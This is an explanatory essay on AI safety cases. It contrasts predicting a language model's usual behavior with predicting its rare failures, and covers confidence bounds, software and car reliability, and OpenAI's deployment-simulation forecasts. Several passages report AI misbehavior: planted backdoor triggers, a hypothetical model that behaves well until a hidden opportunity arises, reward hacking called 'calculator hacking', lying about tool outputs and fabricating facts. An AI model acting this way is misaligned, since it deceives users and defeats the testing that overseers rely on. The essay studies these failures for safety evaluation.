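# Typical-Case and Tail Predictability in AI Safety Arguments

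## What a model usually does and what it might rarely do

Before a company releases a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it tests the model and argues from the results that release is safe enough. This argument is a prediction about the billions of conversations that will follow, based on tests that cover thousands or perhaps a million. Developers can often predict quite well how a model will handle ordinary requests and roughly how often it will make its familiar mistakes. It is harder to predict what the model will do once in ten million conversations, and accurate predictions of its usual behavior help surprisingly little with this.

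Two terms keep these apart. Typical-case predictability means being able to say in advance how a model will usually respond, and how often it shows fairly common failures, under expected use. Tail predictability means being able to say in advance how likely, how bad and of what kind the model's rare, triggered or novel failures will be. ("Tail" is the statistician's word for the thin end of a distribution, where the unlikely values lie.)

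The difference matters most to people who write or judge safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it treats such arguments as a goal it is still working towards.

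### From single answers to a failure rate

A prompt is the text a model receives, made up of a user's question and any earlier conversation, documents or instructions that come with it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, repeats until the answer is complete. Each prompt therefore has a probability distribution over whole answers, so a user who sends the same prompt twice may get different replies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a fixed prompt produces a given behavior in a single sampled answer.

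Prompts vary as well. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs and conditions a model meets in real use, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that nobody can state how reliable a program is without it: two people can run identical software, and one keeps hitting a fault that the other almost never meets. A failure rate, the share of uses in which a defined bad outcome occurs, needs both ingredients:

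failure rate = the sum, over all prompts *x*, of *P*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of real use made up by prompt *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that the prompt elicits the failure. Zhao gives the version for conventional software, where *p*(*x*) is either 0 or 1, but for a language model it can also be anything in between.

A failure rate of one in ten million can mean that every prompt has a one-in-ten-million chance of a bad answer, or that one prompt in ten million always fails and the rest never do. In the first case, a tester can find the failure by resampling any prompt enough times. In the second, the tester has to try a prompt that fails, because resampling the others will never reveal the problem.

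Ordinary training does little about either case. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that developers typically train for the best average performance, which can leave the probability of rare and very harmful events more or less uncontrolled. Suppose training gives one penalty point for each bad answer. A failure that occurs once in ten million answers adds 0.0000001 to the average penalty, so a model can have an excellent average and still go badly wrong on a few inputs. A penalty of a million points for a catastrophe would change this calculation, but only if a catastrophe occurred during training.

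### One failure in ten million conversations

Suppose a model holds a billion conversations a day. That number is roughly realistic, since people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and a conversation can contain several messages. If the model fails badly in one of every 10 million conversations, it fails badly 100 times a day, or about once every 14 minutes.

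Now suppose the developer had tested the model on one million conversations from exactly the same distribution. Each conversation had a 0.9999999 chance of going well, so the chance that all million went well is 0.9999999 to the power of 1,000,000, or about 0.905. The developer would most likely see no failures during testing, and the failures would start on the day of release.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) use the same two figures to illustrate a limit of their method, which feeds the openings of real past conversations to an unreleased model. For one forecast, they estimated that they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. A rate of one in ten million is about 300 times lower. A million conversations without a failure would still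 make much higher failure rates implausible, and the next section uses statistical bounds to work out how much higher.

Expecting about 100 failures every day also assumes that failures are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the same formula as a first approximation, restricted to independent uses under fixed conditions. It leaves out correlated or adversarial behavior. If failures are independent, most days will have between 80 and 120 of them. If they all come from one odd prompt that spreads on social media, there could be none for months and then thousands in an afternoon, even with the same long-run average.

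Software engineers encountered the effect of scale long before language models. Zhao describes a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year on one machine, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. One user can reasonably ignore a 5,000-year fault, but across a million machines it would cause 200 failures a year.

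### Four ways a failure escapes testing

Jones and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a test can miss what happens later. The first is that real use is far larger than the test, so it includes more unlucky answers to ordinary prompts as well as rare prompts that the test did not include. The second is that real use may differ from the test, either because the testers lacked a particular trigger or because something in real use did not exist when they ran the test.

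In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it samples only one answer per request. They gave 313 undisguised harmful requests from a standard test set to five openly available models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

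An automatic judge labeled these answers, and at this scale even rare mistakes affect the results. A judge that raised one false alarm per 10,000 answers would flag about 63% of the requests through those errors alone. Olmo's much lower figure under the same judge suggests that false alarms don't fully explain the 74%, but the 74% is still a rough estimate. These models are also small, so the percentages may not apply to the leading ones.

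A model may fail only on rare prompts, and these need not look unusual to a person. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, but a 28% chance for the worst of the 25 rewordings. Testing only the original wording would have made the topic look safe.

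A trigger is a feature of the input, such as a phrase or a date, that switches a behavior on. It may have arisen by accident in training, or somebody may have planted it, in which case it is called a backdoor. Attackers also search for inputs that break a model, and the Alignment Research Center notes that they may put more resources into the search than the developer's testers did. The Center also describes a harder, hypothetical case in which a model deliberately behaves well until a particular opportunity arises. For example, it might wait until its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet. Testers could not produce that input even if they knew the model was waiting for it.

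**New conditions and abilities.** Williams and colleagues list changes that can make past conversations a poor guide to future ones, such as new applications, world events and newly connected outside tools. They are particularly wary of a model gaining a new way to act. People in the old conversations were using an older model, so they may never have asked for what the new one can do, and replaying more of those conversations will not help.

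If the deployment distribution is known, failures from unlucky samples and rare prompts have a well-defined frequency, because both *P*(*x*) and *p*(*x*) exist. More testing, or better-designed testing, will give a more precise estimate of it. An accidental trigger that appears in everyday traffic also has a frequency, since it is in effect a rare prompt with a very high elicitation probability.

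When a person controls a trigger, that person decides its *P*(*x*), which might be zero for a year and then as high as they like. A tester who knows the trigger can still measure how the model behaves when it appears, but can't use past traffic to estimate how often it will appear. The sum also leaves out any condition that did not exist at test time. People can estimate the probability of such a condition, and sometimes they should, but the estimate is a judgment about the future that no sample of today's conversations can check. The Alignment Research Center similarly says of its own research program that an estimate of tail risk on a fixed set of inputs may provide very little information about the risk in practice.

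### Right on average and predictably right

A good average score can also hide how predictable a system's failures are. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, which all average 62.5% on a measure that covers safety and success. Car A has trouble on winding roads, so its owner can check a map before deciding whether to take it. Car B has the same problem in fog, and the owner of C or D needs to know about both road and fog. E and F fail in patterns that are not related to road and weather in any simple way, so their owners cannot tell in advance which trips are likely to go wrong.

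Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize this kind of predictability over raw performance. A system that fails often can still be useful if people can tell beforehand where it will fail. They cite an experiment in which GPT-3 models, early language models from OpenAI, converted messy data into standard formats. Before each task, a separate small program predicted whether the model would succeed. Rejecting tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures but lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

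They also distinguish uncertainty that better information could remove from randomness that would remain whatever anyone knew. Sampling adds some of this irreducible randomness, so no one can predict exactly which future conversations will produce a failure. Tail predictability only requires predicting the rate, severity and type of failure.

However, their formal measure scores a forecaster by average error over all cases, so it can miss a failure to predict rare events. A forecaster who says "this one will be fine" about every conversation with the model that fails once in ten million is right 99.99999% of the time and earns an almost perfect score, but provides no information about the failures for a safety case. Zhou and colleagues do remark that rare events require more than extrapolating an average. Forecasting accuracy can also be a typical-case statistic, and a high value is not evidence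 about the tail.

A predictable model can still be unsafe. In another of their examples, a language model sorts customer complaints into five departments. A version that always picks a wrong department is exactly as predictable as one that always picks the right one. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 20 would also be easy to predict, since a few hundred test conversations would give a fairly good estimate of the rate, but nobody should release it to give medical advice. A chatbot with a one-in-ten-million failure that nobody foresaw is much less predictable, and whether it is more dangerous depends on what the failure is. Zhao similarly distinguishes reliability from safety, because frequent harmless errors make a service unreliable without making it hazardous.

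A developer that knows about a failure beforehand can block the medical questions, restrict who uses the model, or hold back the release. If it learns of a tail failure only from the first user who runs into it, those measures can protect only later users.

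## Stating the claim and working out how much testing it needs

Nobody can test the statement "the model is safe" until someone has decided what counts as a failure, in what use, and how often is too often. Zhao shows how to make these decisions with an invented example, a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions but can't change their accounts. The company will accept the chatbot only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. This bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at the 95% confidence level. The full claim has eight parts.

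| Part of the claim | Billing chatbot |
|---|---|
| Failure | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is settled |
| Severity | Level 3 or higher on a written scale with an example for each level |
| Unit of use | One billing-dispute conversation, up to an answer, a handover to a human, the customer leaving, or a limit on turns |
| Deployment distribution | The disputes that this company's customers bring, in their usual proportions and wordings |
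| Judge of failure | Written rules or another model, checked against conversations that experts have labeled |
| Tolerated rate | 2.5% of conversations |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Version | The model together with its standing instructions, sampling settings, document search, filters and routing |

Changing any of these changes what the test has to show. For example, one failure per 10 million responses is roughly one per million conversations if each conversation has ten responses. The company also has to decide beforehand whether handing a customer over to a human counts as a success. Zhao gives the scoring rules a separate version number because a stricter judge raises the measured failure rate even when the chatbot hasn't changed.

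The mix of questions people ask a model can matter more than which model they use. In an evaluation that Zhao cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who asks the easier kind nine times out of ten would get about 87% correct answers, while someone with the opposite mix would get about 59%.

Suppose the company tests the chatbot and estimates a failure rate of 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%. Zhao concludes that this evidence doesn't support acceptance, but doesn't prove that the true rate is above 2.5% either. Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would give these figures. If the company kept testing and found 27 failures in 1,500 conversations, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the upper bound would fall just below 2.5% and the chatbot would pass.

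### Finding faults and estimating a rate

Zhao distinguishes two reasons for testing. Debug testing concentrates on hard or suspicious cases to find failures, so that developers can fix their causes. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and estimates how often it will fail. Similarly, a driving instructor keeps returning to the maneuvers a learner gets wrong, while an examiner assesses how the learner drives overall.

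Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is mostly debug testing. If 40 of 200 attacks succeed, the developer has learned a lot about the model's weak points, but 20% is not an estimate of its failure rate in ordinary use. If retraining cuts the figure to 2%, ordinary failures may have fallen by much more or much less than a factor of ten. The same test can both find weak points and estimate the ordinary failure rate if the tester knows how often each kind of case occurs in real use and reweights the results to match.

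A long list of fixed faults is weak evidence of reliability too. Most of the IBM faults that Adams studied mattered far less than a few frequent ones, and frequent faults tend to show up first, so later fixes usually help less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show this with test records from a command-and-control system. After 40 failures and fixes, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time. After 130, it was 1,054. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. They also cite Adams's finding that in some large systems with a long history of fixes, a new fix is eventually as likely to make the software less reliable as more reliable.

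### What a clean record supports

Suppose a model has an unknown failure rate *p*, and a tester runs *n* independent conversations from the deployment distribution without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

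*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* tests with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/*n*, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

The million clean conversations in the earlier example therefore give a bound of three in a million, 30 times the model's actual rate of one in ten million. At a billion conversations a day, the test results would be compatible with up to 3,000 serious failures a day.

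When a test finds failures, the tester can use an exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the test would have only a 5% chance of finding that many failures or fewer.

| Failures found in *n* tests | 95% upper bound | Conversations needed to support "at most 1 in 10 million" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63 million |
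| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105 million |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 170 million |

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the interval to a language model that answers one fixed prompt repeatedly. They use a two-sided version at 99% confidence, which leaves a 0.5% chance of error at each end, so a clean record gives an upper bound of about 5.3/*n* instead of 3/*n*. With a low-randomness setting they saw no harmful answers, and the lower end of the interval stayed at zero however long they sampled, because a clean record can show that a failure is uncommon but not that it is possible. Their interval covers only that prompt's elicitation probability, not the failure rate across all prompts.

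### Conversations, miles and flight hours

Testing a model on thirty million conversations is a lot of work but feasible. A deployed model that has a billion conversations a day reaches that number in 43 minutes. Before release, though, the developer has to produce 30 million realistic conversations and judge each one. At a minute each, human reviewers would need about 250 working years, so in practice another model has to do most of the judging.

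The numbers are worse for cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes accepts when testing components, 64 million miles would be enough.

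Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars do cause deaths, estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

The most quoted requirement for civil aircraft is stricter still, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Running for 3 billion hours without such a failure would support it, but that would take a single system about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the requirement isn't excessive. Even if a system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

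### Why testing alone falls short

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined ways around this and found that each one runs into the same problem. Running more copies helps too little. If software fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

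Repeatedly testing a program and fixing its faults can't reach the required failure rate in a practical amount of time either. Butler and Finelli used records of a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. On the generous assumption that this trend would continue, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

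Engineers can also have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them fail together in only about 3 runs in a trillion. But independence is hard to confirm by testing. If joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show none, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found many more joint failures than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everybody, so separately written versions tend to fail on the same ones.

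Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can run one in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can stand in for more than a million years of operation. Chatbot developers have a similar advantage because they can run thousands of test conversations at the same time, which is why 30 million conversations is feasible when 3 billion flight hours is not. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For open-ended conversations, checking the outputs is harder than running the tests.

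Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a test with no failures. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for *t* hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without one. To give even odds to a billion failure-free hours, that person would first have to see a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also consider other kinds of evidence. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. A good development process helps, but they calculate that after *n* successes in *n* similar projects, the chance of success in the next one is only (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Even if engineers built a system that good, they would not know it until it had been in use for a very long time.

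Their solution is to avoid needing such software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and they were to add separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support a claim of that failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that later standards still recommend statistical testing for the most critical software, although one of them, IEC 61508, states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

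### How much prior evidence can help

The 3/*n* bound uses only a system's test record. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, Strigini (2025) objects that this is unrealistic, since nobody builds a car without precautions that give some confidence before its first mile. Strigini's group prefers to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of doing this without pretending to know too much. The assessor commits only to a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100 million." Many detailed sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the least favorable one. Suppose the developer wants to show a rate of at most one in 10 million. The worst case puts 90% of the belief at exactly one in 100 million and the other 10% just above one in 10 million. After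 *n* clean conversations, the odds that the model meets the target are

9 × *e*^(0.00000009 × *n*)

where 9 stands for the starting odds of 90 to 10, and 0.00000009 is the gap between the two rates. Reaching 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 8.3 million clean conversations instead of 30 million. However, the first million raises confidence only from 90% to 90.8%. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 33 million, slightly more than the ordinary bound requires.

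So prior evidence can save a lot of testing only if it is already strong, and most of the final confidence then comes from that evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, starting at 90% confidence would require a series of eight earlier models that all met the stricter rate of one in 100 million. The developer would need to know that they met it and that the new model is similar enough to count as the ninth. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure similarity between software products, and it is doubtful that a language model with new abilities belongs in any such series. Strigini concluded in 2025 that strong claims remain hard to prove.

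### What Waymo's miles can show

Waymo's robotaxis have almost reached the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. By Waymo's figures, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. If no crash in those miles had killed anyone, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. A single death would raise it to 1.75. Even with no deaths, the mileage is barely enough to support "no deadlier than the average driver" and far too little to show that the cars are ten times less deadly.

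Injuries are common enough to support a much firmer claim. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Its figures imply that its cars had roughly 3 of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The upper bound for 3 events is 7.75, which is still only about 13% of the human figure. This calculation treats the human benchmark as exact, which it isn't, but the gap is wide. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

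These results apply to the places where the cars drive. Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. A national death rate that includes highways and country roads is therefore not a good benchmark for them. A single average doesn't fit every city either. *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that the advantage found in the independent study did not extend to Austin. Austin accounts for less than 8% of Waymo's miles, so even a poor record there would barely change the overall rate.

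It also matters when the evidence arrives. Derek Jones, another member of Strigini's mailing list, called Kalra and Paddock's 400 years silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers, and a fleet of 100,000 assumes that it has already been allowed. Evidence from a chatbot's first 43 minutes of use has the same drawback, because users are exposed to any failures while the test is still running.

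### What breaks the bound

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the tests are independent, the judge is accurate and the model doesn't change. If any of these assumptions is false, the bound can weaken by more than years of extra testing would improve it.

Suppose a test of 30 million clean conversations consists of 300,000 different opening prompts, each run 100 times. If failures come from bad luck in sampling, and every prompt carries about the same small risk, the bound is still one in 10 million. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the repeats add no information, so the effective size is 300,000 and the test supports a bound of only one in 100,000. Most real cases lie in between. For groups of *m* related tests, survey statisticians approximate the effective size as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of tests and *r* is the correlation within a group. With groups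 of 100, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective size from 30 million to about 2.8 million. Zhao recommends recording which tests share a user, a set of retrieved documents or a server, so that analysts can at least estimate the correlation.

A judge that misses failures weakens the bound in proportion. If it catches half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. This adjustment only works if the judge misses failures at random, but a judge can miss an entire kind of failure every time. Zhao warns that several judges may agree because they share a bias, so the developer needs cases that experts have checked. Some failures don't show in the conversation. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how engineers distinguish evident failures from hidden ones, such as a rarely used valve that has stuck open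 and goes unnoticed until an emergency. A security hole in code that a model has written is hidden in the same way.

The third condition is the easiest to break by accident. Suppose a tester finds one failure after 29 million conversations without any, and the developer retrains the model to remove it. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free conversations goes back to zero, because retraining may have introduced a new failure. Littlewood and Strigini write that a bad fix can increase unreliability without limit, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long run without failures. Changing the filters or standing instructions raises the same problem.

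Repeated testing causes a subtler error. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit still has a 5% chance of a clean record. A developer who patches and retests such a model 20 times without lowering that rate has about a 64% chance of getting at least one clean record. If the safety case reports only the last test, readers can't tell how many came before it.

### When some failures are much worse than others

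So far, this section has treated all failures as equally severe. Industrial engineers usually sort risks by both probability and severity, and demand lower probabilities for worse outcomes. According to MIRI, the highest single risk that well-run American oil and gas companies routinely accept is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. They would not accept the same odds of poisoning a nearby city. A safety case for a model can also set a different tolerated failure rate for each level of severity. Supporting a limit of one nuisance per 1,000 conversations takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and supporting a limit of one serious harm per 10 million conversations takes about 30 million.

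Tests usually underestimate an average loss that combines all the levels. Suppose one model makes a $10 mistake in every 1,000 conversations, and another makes a $100,000 mistake in every 10 million. Both lose one cent per conversation on average. A test of the first model over a million conversations would find about 1,000 mistakes, enough to estimate the average loss well. The same test of the second model would have a 90% chance of finding no mistakes, which would put its estimated loss at zero.

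This gets worse when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total. The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month. About once a year it has a month with $5 million in claims, and about once a decade a month with $25 million. The essay concludes that the expected loss is infinite. If those figures mean months *at least* that bad, a simple power law that fits them gives a finite average of $3 million, which is still enough to ruin the company. Yet claims stay below the insurer's income in three months out of four, so its accounts could look healthy for a while.

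The average does become infinite if the tail is somewhat heavier. When the chance of a loss greater than *x* shrinks in proportion to 1/*x*^*a*, the average is finite only if *a* is greater than 1. Commenters on the essay object that real losses have a ceiling, since an insurer can't pay out more than the total of its policies. They are right, but with such a heavy tail the average then depends mostly on how high the ceiling is, which can't be inferred from a short record without disasters. The objection doesn't affect the essay's other point, that an insurer that learns from each fire and prevents the yearly ones will have far fewer fires and fewer warnings, but almost the same exposure to the worst fires.

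If we know nothing about how severe failures are, a clean test record limits the average loss only to the highest failure rate consistent with that record, multiplied by the worst possible loss. Suppose the worst possible failure would cost $10 billion. Then 30 million clean conversations, which limit the failure rate to about 1 in 10 million, limit the average loss to $1,000 per conversation. Lowering that limit to one cent by testing alone would take 3 trillion clean conversations, or about eight years of traffic at a billion conversations a day.

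## Predicting ordinary behavior before release

Failures that occur in a few dozen of every 100,000 replies need far less testing than one-in-ten-million catastrophes. A few hundred thousand realistic conversations contain enough of them to count, and a company that already runs a chatbot has such conversations in its logs. Williams and colleagues based their forecasting method, deployment simulation, on these logs. It has five steps:

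1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that a grading model will use to recognize each kind, and count. The share of simulated replies that show a misbehavior is the forecast of its rate after release.
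5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. Compare the results with the forecasts, and check whether the list missed anything important.

For the failure-rate sum, the method takes *P*(*x*), the mix of prompts, from the old model's users and estimates *p*(*x*) by sampling replies from the new model. It samples only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react or how the conversation would continue. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

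Fixing the graders in advance stops anyone from redefining a misbehavior after seeing how often it occurs, but it doesn't make the graders accurate. If they miss half the cases both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

### What OpenAI forecast

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and removed identifying information first. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, access through other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply to a large but filtered part of people's use of these models.

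The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouraging a user to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The other nine are forms of misaligned behavior, such as inventing a tool's output. One of those nine is calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This is a kind of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how work is scored instead of doing it properly.

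Williams and colleagues compared their forecast with two simpler ones to see whether the extra work improved accuracy. OpenAI already tests new models on "challenging prompts", which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave, and the first forecast uses the change in that score. The second forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did.

The table gives eight of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

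| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
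| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### Which way the rates moved

The simulation did best at predicting whether a misbehavior would become more or less common. It can be compared directly with the challenging prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three releases, the actual rates of these nine changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation gave the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the simulation was right for 84% of changes that large.

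Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of them concern extremism. No model gave a bad answer to the challenging prompts about extremism, so this test showed no change each time, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Still, the ties show a weakness of fixed test sets, which can't detect differences between models once every model passes. In actual use, the extremism rate rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

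The 92% figure covers only rates that changed at least 1.5-fold. Nobody knows before release which rates those will be, so a developer can't tell whether a given forecast belongs to the group that is usually right. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Some of the simulation's errors were falsely reassuring. For GPT-5.2, it predicted a fall in disallowed sexual content, but the actual rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. It also predicted that self-harm failures would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, but the actual rate barely changed.

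### How close the forecasts came

Across all 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

Both figures are less impressive than they seem. Actual rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, so anyone who knows which misbehaviors are common will get a high correlation. The published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a baseline that assumes rates had not changed since GPT-5.2. The median error was roughly 1.5-fold for both, but the largest error was 21-fold for the simulation and about fivefold for the baseline.

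In their main test, Williams and colleagues likewise found no overall gain over last time's rate. They scored each forecast with

score = −[*f* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *f*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the forecast rate, *f* is the rate they later measured, and lower is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 misbehaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. It won 8 of 11 comparisons where the rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, and only 3 of 9 where it had changed less. This makes sense, because last time's rate is very hard to beat when little has changed, and the simulation adds errors of its own.

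This scoring method gives most weight to common misbehaviors. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, and this worsened the score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did, because fabricated facts are about nine times as common. The 3.5-fold error on extremism was also larger than the one on fabricated facts, but it worsened the score only about a fortieth as much. A developer could therefore improve the average score a good deal without forecasting the rarest misbehaviors on the list any better.

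The direction of the errors also matters for a safety argument. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 misbehaviors and too high for seven. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. It implied that this misbehavior would become much rarer than it had been with GPT-5.2, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

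The researchers publicly registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on April 20, and did not look at the actual rates until April 21. The results above therefore come from forecasts made without knowing the outcome, but not entirely before release. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative.

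The April forecasts initially beat the challenging prompts, but Williams and colleagues then found an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. After they fixed the error, the simulation was still ahead on 6 of 9 kinds of content, and an advantage that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. They do not treat this as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the results.

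### Unrealistic conditions and changed conversations

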